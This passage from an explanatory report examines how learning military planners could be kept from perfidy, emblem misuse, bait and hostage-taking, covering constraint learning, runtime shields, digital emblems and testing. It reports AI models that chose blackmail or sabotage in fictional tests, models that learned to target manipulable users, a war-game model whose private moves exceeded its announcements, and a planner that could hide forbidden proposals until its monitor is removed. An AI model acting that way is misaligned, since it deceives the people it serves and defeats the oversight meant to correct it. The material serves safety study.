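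A designer could also leave out the labels and have the system infer the limits from records of lawful conduct. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tests this approach in simulated navigation and control tasks. In four settings, its method scored well below an earlier one on a measure of violations (for example, 0.042 compared with 0.174 in one and 0.080 compared with 0.140 in another), but the score never reached zero.

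The method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) makes the learner pessimistic about situations unlike those the experts had met. It reduced violations on four tasks, but also reduced reward on those that involved a lot of interaction with objects. Where demonstrations were sparse, it could be too cautious or not cautious enough.

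Demonstrations are likely to be sparse in war. The records of a law-abiding army contain no examples of supply trucks marked with red crosses, but they do not show whether the officers refused to misuse the emblem, never thought of it, or lacked the means. A system learning from these records could infer either "never claim protection falsely" or "keep trucks green", because both rules fit the records equally well.

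### Matching a rule and following it

The philosopher Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, bases a general objection on this kind of uncertainty. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) argues that following the law of war is much harder than people assume. Its rules range from very specific to very abstract, and many depend on words such as "reasonable", whose meaning varies between communities. Rules also have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally taken this to forbid assassination in wartime, though a reader could hardly guess that from the sentence alone.

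Schieman himself raises the obvious reply that a machine may not need to follow the law in any deep sense, and that commanders may only need it to act as the law requires. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that armed robots could be worth building if they broke the law less often than soldiers do, and soldiers break it fairly often. If a machine never fires on an ambulance, the patients inside are equally safe whether or not it understands the rule. Schieman has some sympathy with this reply and does not claim to refute it.

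Schieman draws on Paul Boghossian, who holds that people follow a rule only if they accept it and their acceptance explains what they do. Schieman wears shoes while he types, which is consistent with a rule that typists must wear shoes, but he is not following any such rule. Likewise, a machine might spare civilians without following a rule that requires it to. Schieman also argues that, in practice, a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would at best learn something that closely resembles the law. It might learn to spare civilians, other things being equal, whereas the law forbids ever targeting them. Nobody can read the learned rule out of the system, so nobody can be sure which of the two it has learned.

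The practical part is the more serious one for these bans. The rule on emblems depends only on whether someone misused the sign, so a machine that reliably never misuses it complies fully. But it must also comply in situations that training did not cover, where having learned a rule that only resembles the law can change who is killed.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this worry in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese score almost the same, so the mouse may learn either. They prove that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass as good enough if the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

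Suppose the convoy planner can use a false transponder code in 1% of its training scenarios and can use only paint in the rest. A planner that has learned "paint no red crosses" behaves perfectly in 99% of them. If scores run from 0 to 1, its mistakes in the other 1% lower its average score by at most 0.01. A designer who stops training once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible could accept this planner, and in a war where every truck has a transponder, it might break the law on every trip. The proof shows that this can happen but does not establish how often it will.

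As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary pick the training situations. It picks those where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible one, so a mouse that always runs to the corner soon meets mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In theory, a policy trained to within a small error against a perfect adversary stays within that error for any mix of the same situations. In their experiments, training on random mazes produced mice with the wrong goal. Current adversarial methods did better but sometimes failed too.

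The guarantee holds only if the simulator can produce situations that would reveal a violation and the reward is correct in those situations. If the detector misses false transponder codes, a planner that uses them appears to be doing very well, and the adversary's training does not push it to generate more such situations.

### How far trained restraint carries over

A system can break a limit in new conditions even if the limit is easy to measure. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained training algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. The trained systems recommended insulin and meals and had to keep blood sugar within safe bounds. Systems that kept to the bounds for the patients in training often broke them for new patients, whose bodies responded differently in ways the systems could not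 observe directly. This happened across types of diabetes, age groups and algorithms.

An army would face a similar problem if the real enemy respected the red cross less than the simulated one, or if its soldiers stopped less readily for the wounded. Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety with a filter that checked each recommendation during use. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise advises designers to combine flexible penalties in training with hard limits in operation.

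Language models are more promising, because designers can train them on reasons as well as examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic worked on a model that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. When they first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI declined to misbehave, its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

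Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, although these conversations were quite unlike the tests and 28 times less text was needed. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Training on scenarios close to the tests could improve the test results without improving the model's general conduct much. Kutasov and colleagues consider that risky because it hides the remaining problem.

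These results partly support Schieman, because the model learned surprisingly little from examples of correct conduct and much more from explanations. But the results also weaken his doubt that learned patterns can extend to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found similar evidence at OpenAI. They mixed a small amount of training for traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations. Training for good behaviour in health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other fields.

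A general aversion to deceiving people, however, might lead a military planner to reject lawful ruses too. It would then behave like the planner with too large a penalty, which gave up its decoys and took the open road. The training has to teach the purpose of the rule, so that the planner learns why a painted red cross is worse than a wooden tank.

It may help to train a model on documents that discuss how it should behave before training it on examples of good conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* and found that two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. So the same examples can support more than one rule, as Schieman feared, but designers have some influence over which one a model learns.

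Later training can undo these gains, and a military planner would probably be trained in several stages, such as general text, then law, then tactics. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of stages shapes behaviour in new situations. The paper compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

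In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied how models with safety training change when they go on to learn by trial and error. They rewarded 11 language models for pleasing simulated users, half of whom preferred answers that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The models could learn to tell these users from the rest. A planner that used false red crosses only against law-abiding enemies would be selective in much the same way.

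Larger models did less harm when they played a life coach and the prompt described the user as easily influenced (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84). In two other settings, where the model had to infer what kind of user it faced, larger models did more harm (0.81 and 0.72). Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would behave harmfully. An army therefore could not assume that a larger model, or one with good test scores, would remain safe while it learned tactics.

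The source of the training material also mattered. These models learned only from answers they had produced themselves, so a model that rarely proposed something harmful had little chance to be rewarded for it. Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on material from outside the model bypasses this protection. A planner that never proposes a false surrender may therefore not learn to do so from its own simulated battles, but it could learn the tactic from records of what worked for others.

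## Limits imposed from outside the learned part of the system

A planner that has learned false surrender from someone else's records can carry it out only if the rest of the system allows it. Engineers can therefore leave the learned part unchanged and either remove the equipment that a forbidden act requires or add a check on the planner's proposals before the vehicles act on them. States and aid organisations can also change the signs of protection to make them harder for a machine to fake.

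### Removing the means

The most dependable limit is on equipment. If the convoy's trucks have no medical transponder and nobody on the base will paint medical emblems on them on the planner's orders, the planner cannot use false medical markings, whatever its training rewarded. Similarly, if the network defender can only choose decoys from a fixed catalogue, as in CAGE Challenge 2, it cannot pose as the ICRC unless a person has put an ICRC decoy in the catalogue. But a fixed catalogue also prevents it from inventing new decoys, which was a reason to use a learning system.

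Physically removing hardware is safer than deleting an option from a menu, because a language-model planner that can write and run programs might rebuild a deleted function but cannot install a missing transponder on a truck.

Some planners have a legitimate need for medical signals because they also direct ambulances. An army could assign the ambulances to a separate planner that controls no armed vehicles, and prevent every other planner from using the medical emblem.

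Engineers cannot remove a truck's ability to drive slowly, so an unmarked truck can still follow an ambulance's usual route at the usual speed and time. This does not breach the emblem rule, because the truck displays no emblem. But if the enemy mistakes it for an ambulance, and soldiers on board then open fire and kill someone, the act may well be perfidy. Using civilians as bait or shields takes even less equipment.

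A planner can also spread a tactic over several machines. Suppose engineers remove the radios from all armed drones so that none of them can falsely offer to surrender. The planner can still have an unarmed drone make the offer, then attack with the armed ones when the enemy comes out to accept it. Every drone stays within its own limits, so a person or a program has to check the whole plan.

### The ethical governor

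Ronald Arkin made the best-known early proposal for such a check, an "ethical governor" for armed robots, in work published between 2007 and 2009. The robot's ordinary software would generate a response to what it sensed, and the governor would compare that response with the laws of war and the mission's orders before the robot could act. Nallur lists two related options in Arkin's design, one that constrains how the robot forms its plans and one that converts an unethical action into an acceptable one.

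Arkin's architecture did not settle how the machine should decide whether an act is permissible. Nallur thinks no known governor could judge whether the harm from an attack is proportionate. Designers must also choose the rules in advance, so a governor works poorly in situations they did not foresee, which is where the tactics that a system learns for itself tend to come from.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, objected that the governor was a bottleneck that might block many legitimate attacks, and that it learned nothing by itself and depended on people to adjust it. For the three bans, its inability to learn looks more like an advantage, because a fixed governor keeps the rules that engineers and lawyers approved. If it learned from the same battles as the planner, it might come to make the same mistakes. Musandu himself would allow a weapon's unsupervised learning to restrain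 an attack but never to start one.

### How a shield works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) formalize the idea of an external check as a "shield", a runtime monitor that a program builds from a written rule and a rough model of the surroundings. They prove that the shield enforces the rule as long as the model is correct.

In one example, a learning program opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

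1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Here G means "always" and X means "one second later":

   G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In the water-tank example, one part of the safety rule requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and a similar clause covers opening. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a diagram of states such as "closed for one second", in which a breach of the rule leads to an error state. The software combines the automaton with the model of the tank and treats the result as a game in which the water always behaves in the worst way the model allows. It then finds every state from which the program can avoid the error state forever. The tank's game has 602 states. During operation, the shield checks each action that the learning program proposes,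 lets it through if it leads to one of those safe states, and otherwise substitutes an action that does.

The finished shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, which is already too much. A monitor that acted only when the level reached 100 would be too late.

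The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the inflow were really 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the floor, even though the shield had worked as designed.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields in a small driving simulation. The shielded program never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In all their tests, shielded programs scored at least as well as unshielded ones. But the problems were simple, and the shield received accurate information about walls, oxygen or water.

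A shield does not necessarily teach the planner to avoid forbidden actions. In one version, the planner receives the reward for the substitute action as though it had chosen that action itself, so it has no reason to stop proposing the forbidden one. In another, it receives a penalty, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in what it has learned. Either way, the shield has to stay on in service. A convoy planner might propose using red crosses for years without anyone noticing, then start using them once the shield was switched off.

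### A rule for emblems

The ban on misusing emblems fits this method well. A possible rule for each truck is

G(emblem → medical),

where "emblem" is true if the truck displays a red cross, and "medical" is true if a register kept by people lists the truck as used only for medical transport. The automaton needs just one safe state and an error state.

Suppose the planner submits its options in order of preference, with false medical markings first, lawful decoys second and the open road third. The shield rejects the markings, because the register lists the trucks as supply trucks, and allows the decoys, which is the result that good training was supposed to produce. If the planner submitted only the markings, the shield would substitute whatever safe action its designers had fixed beforehand, which could be the open road.

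Lookahead is also useful here. If removing a painted cross takes an hour, the shield must not let an ambulance be used as a supply truck until its crew has removed the cross.

The other bans do not reduce to a rule like this. The table shows the nearest simple candidates.

| Ban | Simple rule | What it wrongly blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of emblems | No emblem on a vehicle that is not on the medical register | A real ambulance missing from the register | A false entry in the register |
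| Perfidy | No shooting after an offer to surrender | Self-defence if the enemy ignores the offer | A feigned wound, or imitation through movement |
| Bait | No shooting within 300 metres of a casualty | Defence of a medical evacuation | An ambush 400 metres away |
| Hostage-taking | No cordon around civilians for more than a day | A lawful siege that lets nobody bargain with their passage | A threat carried out within hours |

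The emblem rule also produces errors, but clerks can fix them by correcting the register. The problem in the other rows is the form of the rule. A temporal-logic rule of this kind is checked against one sequence of events at a time, using only facts that the shield can read. Perfidy depends on the enemy's belief that the law protects someone, and bait depends on whether the plan works better because civilians are in danger. The shield can read neither fact. Two drones may wait at the same crossroads for the same two hours and fire at the same column, one because the road narrows there and the other because a bus has crashed nearby. The sequence of events can be identical, so a rule based only on that sequence cannot forbid one attack and allow the other.

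Staff can use a simulator to make the comparison while they prepare a plan. The shield can then enforce the conditions they attach to the plan, such as a route, a distance or a deadline for opening a cordon, but it cannot detect that those conditions are wrong.

Checking plans for many machines also takes a lot of computation. If each of seven drones needed a model as large as the one for the water tank, a shield that covered every combination would have to handle 602⁷ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. Researchers have looked for ways to avoid this problem, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work on shields for several agents and for agents that can observe only part of their situation. Military planners are in the latter position, largely because they cannot observe an enemy's intentions.

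### Learned pilots in a real aircraft

The strongest practical evidence for external limits comes from the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had also run the AlphaDogfight trials, used learned programs to fly it from late 2022. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the programs (DARPA, 2023), which had trained in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

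In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a limit on minimum separation has to take effect well before the aircraft reach it.

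Safety pilots sat in the cockpit with a switch that could turn the learned programs off, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the pilots never had to take over. The aircraft also had a "safety trip system", according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. A monitor watches a controller that nobody can fully verify, and switches control to a simpler, well-tested system or a person when the aircraft gets close to a limit.

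The arrangement let the teams change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights and fly a revised program within hours of the previous flight. Without the safety system, each new version would presumably have needed a much longer check first. For a weapon that learns new tactics, the same speed would be useful but risky, because a version that is safe to fly may still have acquired an unlawful tactic.

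The tests mainly measured whether the programs followed the rules for training flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that DARPA found no violations of rules that express "safety and ethical norms". The programme's manager told Breaking Defense (2024) that asking who won the dogfights missed much of what the tests had achieved. The dogfight results are classified.

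Completing 21 flights without a violation is a success, though on a small scale. A program that broke a rule on one flight in twenty would still have a 34% chance of doing the same. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not test one fixed program. The word "ethical" overstates what the tests could show, because the mock fights included no civilians to hide behind and nobody who might surrender. The laboratory's officials planned to keep using the X-62A to test autonomy and models of uncrewed aircraft.

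Flight-safety rules are easier to enforce than the three bans because an aircraft can measure distances, physics determines how much room it needs to turn away, and the rules don't depend on what the other pilot believes.

An aircraft near a limit usually has a safe way out, such as breaking off and climbing, but a safe substitute for a forbidden tactic is harder to find. If the tactic is displaying a false emblem, the system can leave the emblem off. But if drones have closed the roads out of a town to put pressure on its garrison, ordering them to hold position continues the offence, so they must open the roads. If a planner has falsely offered to surrender and enemy soldiers are walking towards its vehicles, even a sudden retreat might lead to shooting. The substitute may be to actually surrender, but armies are unlikely to program a system to do that.

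### An emblem that computers can check

All these limits apply to the side that might cheat, and an enemy has to take them on trust. A digital emblem would let the enemy check a claim to protection independently. The ICRC has chosen to develop a design called ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem) for computers that serve medical and humanitarian work.

ADEM relies on digital signatures. A hospital holds a secret key, a long number its software uses to sign messages, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Under the *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), the hospital signs a short statement, the emblem, that lists the internet addresses it wants to mark as protected and gives a start date and an expiry date. An authority, such as a state, signs an endorsement of the hospital's key. An attacker's software that finds the emblem checks both signatures, the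 dates and whether the endorsement covers those addresses.

The network defender that might pose as the ICRC can copy a logo, but it cannot sign an emblem in the ICRC's name without the ICRC's key. If it copies a genuine emblem, the addresses it lists will not match the defender's own. The defender could sign with a key of its own, but Linker strongly advises against accepting a signature whose key the checker has no reason to trust. Kwik and Wiese consider it extremely unlikely that such a defender would fake an emblem of this kind.

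An attacker must also be able to check for the emblem without revealing itself. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) points out that otherwise dishonest operators could use emblems to detect attackers, who would then stop checking for them. The draft also requires that hospitals be able to remove their emblems, because marking a server may attract attackers. *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) compares the emblem to a painted red cross, which does not reveal who has looked at it and does not stop a bullet.

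A signature proves who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. The ICRC wants no central body to control the emblem, so each state would authorise its own medical services, as it does now, and a dishonest state could endorse a military server. Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, add that ADEM relies on the honesty of whoever runs a marked system, and that a dishonest operator could let unprotected machines share the system's protection. They propose special hardware that ties the emblem to one physical device. Their prototype adds about 144 milliseconds to each secure connection, but it depends on hardware from which attackers have sometimes extracted keys. An attacker also has to enter the computer secretly before they can check the emblem.

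Even so, ADEM would make cheating by a learning system less likely, because somebody would have to give the system a signing key. An army can keep the keys with its medical service and require a person to approve each use. Public logs of the keys would also help investigators after a false claim, because an organisation could not easily deny that a key was its own.

The digital emblem was still a prototype in 2026. Kwik and Wiese mention a test at a CCDCOE exercise, and Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports trials by several national Red Cross societies, but neither gives results. On 9 July the ICRC launched a second phase, which it expects to take several years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) quotes the ICRC's director-general as saying no recognised digital emblem yet exists.

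Technical standards for digital emblems are running late. According to *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, planned a last round of comments on the requirements by November 2025, but they were still a working draft in July 2026. States would then have to put the emblem into law. An ICRC lawyer told Swissinfo that this step would allow the rules against misuse of the red cross to apply fully to the digital version. States made a similar change in 1977, when they defined a flashing blue light for medical aircraft whose crosses nobody could see at night.

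### Signs that nobody can certify

ADEM marks computers on a network, so it would not help a drone recognise a field hospital. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a physical counterpart that an autonomous weapon could detect. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the source, look up the position in a database and exchange a radio signal with a tag at the hospital. If everything matched, the weapon would break off its attack.

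A signal that automatically stops weapons is more tempting to abuse than a painted cross, as Hinck and colleagues acknowledge. A person might notice that a supposed hospital is full of tanks, while a drone may turn away without its operators learning why. Hinck and colleagues recommend certificates that a neutral body can revoke, but a standard certificate takes up one or two kilobytes and may not fit on a simple radio tag, which holds about one.

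Wounded and surrendering soldiers cannot carry a radar beacon. Hinck and colleagues consider putting radio tags on all hand-held weapons instead, so that an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected. Every country would have to tag its existing rifles, and a soldier could gain protection by removing his tag. A broken tag would have the same effect. The autonomous weapon would also spare an unarmed soldier who was still fighting in some other way.

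The other suggestion is to train software on drone footage to recognise injury and surrender from posture. This puts the burden on the attacker, as the law already does, but a camera can only record how a person looks. A certificate would not help, because a soldier's status can change within a second and no authority is there to sign one. A soldier who has lost his equipment and his unit must still be able to surrender by raising his hands, but an enemy who intends to shoot can make the same gesture.

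## Testing for tactics that nobody has foreseen

No external limit can catch every false surrender, so an army also has to test whether its own system would attempt one. Testers can run the system many times in a simulator and count the violations, but finding none is weaker evidence than they might think.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a planner commits a violation in a share p of its missions. The chance that it completes n independent test missions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. It is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 missions without a violation, testers can rule out violation rates above 1% with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 missions without a violation, or about 47,000 in total if exactly one occurs.

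One computer that simulates a mission in a minute could finish 30,000 missions in three weeks, but 30,000 field exercises that last a day each would take 82 years. Even a rate of one violation in 10,000 missions may be too high, because an army that used a planner with that rate for 1,000 missions a day could expect about 36 violations a year.

A developer might also pass the test by chance after trying enough versions. A planner that commits a violation in 1 mission in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 missions without one. If the developer tests ten versions with this violation rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Anyone reading the results therefore needs to know how many versions failed.

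### When the test differs from the war

The 3/n rule assumes that the test missions are a random sample of the missions the system will carry out in war. Testers who run 100 scenarios 300 times each get 30,000 results, but from a sample of only 100 scenarios. If the planner's fault appears in 1% of all possible scenarios, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will reveal it, however often the testers repeat them.

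Testers cannot draw a random sample of situations from a future war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that its makers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them, because the makers kept adjusting it to suit the test location. Similarly, if designers correct a planner after every failed test, it may end up behaving well only in those tests.

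The rule also assumes that the testers notice every violation. If their detector catches only a share r, the bound rises to 3/(rn). If it catches 5%, 30,000 clean missions rule out only violation rates above 1 in 500. For a tactic nobody has thought of, r may be zero, and then no number of clean missions is evidence against it.

The comparison with a lawless enemy partly solves this problem because it can expose a tactic that nobody has named. In a simulator, testers can also look up why the enemy held its fire, which a vehicle in the field cannot do.

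### What the simulator must contain

A simulation can reveal a forbidden tactic only if it makes that tactic possible and useful to the planner. It needs opponents who respect protected status or care about civilians, people whose protection the planner could exploit, and the means to exploit it. The table lists what each tactic requires.

| Tactic | Opponents who | Protected persons | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
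| False medical markings | Spare marked vehicles | Patients in real ambulances | Paint, transponders, network identities |
| False surrender | Stop firing and come forward | Soldiers who honestly surrender | Radio messages, or movements that look like surrender |
| Bait | Stop to help the injured | People who can get hurt | A choice of where and how long to wait |
| Shields | Hold their fire near civilians | Residents who come and go | A choice of where to park or launch |
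| Hostage-taking | Give something up for captives | People who want to leave | Control of the exits and a way to bargain |

A test that leaves out one type of enemy can miss the fault completely. Against an enemy that ignores the red cross, lawful decoys work better for the invented convoy than false markings. A planner that adapts to its enemy would therefore choose decoys and pass a test against only that enemy, then paint red crosses in a war against an enemy that honours them. Similarly, the attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 ignore whether a target appears to belong to the ICRC, so even a million games against them would not show whether a defender would pose as the ICRC.

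The tests need to include enough missions in which all three ingredients occur together. If each ingredient is present in a tenth of the missions, independently of the others, all three occur together in only one mission in a thousand, or 30 out of 30,000. The upper bound on the violation rate under those combined conditions is then about 10%.

The means of carrying out a banned tactic are probably the hardest part of the simulator to get right, because programmers have to include actions that they never expected anyone to misuse. For example, a simulated truck cannot follow an ambulance's timetable if the simulator has no ambulances or timetable. Testers should also switch off the planner's learning while they use such a simulator, because it contains everything the planner needs to discover the tactics itself.

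### Searching for rare failures

Random testing wastes most of its missions on situations where nothing could go wrong. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured this with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. A random tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training had taken.

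Earlier versions of the humanoid fell more often, and often for related reasons, so Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on those falls to predict how likely the humanoid was to fall from any given starting position. Their search program then drew many positions at random, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median search took 33 runs, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a program that drove a simulated car, the search typically found a crash in 5 runs instead of 1,000.

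The same predictor can help testers estimate how common failures are. Suppose that crossings watched by a law-abiding enemy make up 1% of a planner's real missions. Testers can make them half of 10,000 test missions and count each violation at such a crossing as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a violation. If they find 50 violations, all at these crossings, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would have produced about one violation in the same number of missions, too few for a useful estimate. The correction works only if the testers know how common such crossings are in real missions, which they can only guess for a future war.

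Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the finished system fails in ways that look nothing like its earlier failures. This is a serious limitation for the convoy planner, because if training had moved it from painted red crosses to false transponder codes, the search would still be directed at situations that favour paint. The experiments also had a measurable definition of failure, since the humanoid had fallen if its head dropped below a certain height, and perfidy has no comparable measure.

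Testers now also use language models to write the scenarios. For a study published in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an automated process to produce 100 detailed hacking exercises. A language model simulated the computers and websites that the tested model tried to reach. This approach can produce more varied situations than shuffling starting positions, and a similar process could write sieges and ambushes. But AISI designed its scenarios around a kind of attack it had already seen. If scenarios were written to look for any breach of the law, testers would still need a judge that could recognise one.

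### Proving that a network cannot misbehave

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a neural network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range, rather than testing a sample of those inputs.

For example, suppose a tiny network decides whether to display a medical emblem. Its input x, between 0 and 1, measures how reliably the enemy has spared marked vehicles. It calculates

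s = 2 × max(0, x − 0.5) − 1

and displays the emblem only if s is above zero. A verifier follows the range of possible values through each step. Since x lies between 0 and 1, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The max operation turns this into a range from 0 to 0.5, doubling gives 0 to 1, and subtracting 1 gives −1 to 0. The network therefore never displays the emblem, for any of the infinitely many values of x.

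In larger networks, this simple method is too cautious because it allows for outputs that can't occur. If a network subtracts a quantity from itself, the answer is always zero, but a verifier that uses only the quantity's range, say 0 to 1, will allow anything from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track how quantities depend on one another or divide the inputs into smaller ranges, but both approaches take more computing time.

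In 2017, Stanford researchers proved properties of neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which can each be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier can exclude most of these without checking each one. Current verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually to prove that small changes to one particular picture cannot change its label. Language-model planners have billions of parameters, which makes them far too large for these methods to be practical.

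A verifier can only check a property written in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, and for the three bans, writing that property is a bigger obstacle than the network's size. "No emblem on a truck that the register lists as a supply truck" can be written this way, but a shield can enforce it without any proof about the network. "No plan that works better because people are hurt" requires comparing two versions of events, which takes a mathematical model of how enemy soldiers respond to injured people. A proof would be only as good as that model. The inputs are also hard to specify, because nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show a wounded man.

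### Asking language models to break the law

Language models are easier to test, because testers can ask them for something unlawful. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado did this with eight models in *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), and most refused. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the test used 322 prompts on matters such as targeting civilians, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusal 80% of the time. The same work calls these abilities encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they last through long exchanges or when a model acts with little supervision.

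A refusal test is also the wrong test for discovered tactics, because it begins with an unlawful request. An officer who asks for a way to get a convoy across a road has made a lawful request. If the planner proposes painting red crosses on the vehicles, the violation is in its reply.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *WARBENCH*. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Some of the legal problems involved human shields or military targets next to protected buildings. They measured how many of the legal constraints each model named and how often its plan complied. Claude Opus 4.6 named 90.4% of the constraints and complied 92.0% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, named 25.4% and complied 31.0% of the time.

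Because models that named more constraints also complied more often, Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to notice the law. That would be good news, since designers can teach a model to notice more. But the inference is rather weak, because more capable models tend to do better on both measures. All nine models also complied more often than they named the constraint, which suggests that the sensible military option was sometimes lawful anyway. Discovered tactics are a problem because they make military sense but are unlawful.

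Another weakness in the scoring is that the three language models that judged the answers were also among the nine under test. They used checklists written by experts in military law. The breakdown of violations has no separate category for perfidy or hostage-taking. Most violations involved disproportionate force (38%), protected sites (27%) or indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19%).

Li and colleagues also compressed the three smallest models by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, as an army might do to fit a model into a vehicle. Compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and by more than half for the other two. Testing the full model in a laboratory may therefore reveal little about how the compressed one will behave in the field.

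### War games

Harmful choices can also build up over time, which a test with a single question will not reveal. In the 90 simulated conflicts described earlier, Drinkall assigned an expected number of civilian casualties to every strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and it rose for all three models. The casualty figures are rough estimates from a few historical attacks, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

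The samples are small. Gemini 2.5 struck a civilian target in 5 of its 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 35%. More runs would narrow that range, but they would not test compliance with the three bans, because the models could choose only among strikes, messages, cyber operations and military posturing. These categories do not include feigning protected status, taking hostages or using civilians as bait.

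In his 21 nuclear crisis games, Payne found that a change in circumstances could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 usually appeared cautious in games without a deadline, using nuclear weapons 17% of the time, but it used them in every game with a deadline. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have approved the model without seeing how it behaved under a deadline. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

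The models' honesty also varied with the stakes. Each turn, they announced a move and privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose moves at low levels of escalation, they matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Tests for false surrender that use minor incidents could therefore miss deception that appears when the stakes are higher.

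No model made a concession in any of the games, although the list offered eight, up to complete surrender. A planner with the same habits would not offer to surrender in good faith, so if it ever made such an offer, its operators would have good reason to check what it planned to do next.

### Stating a rule and following it

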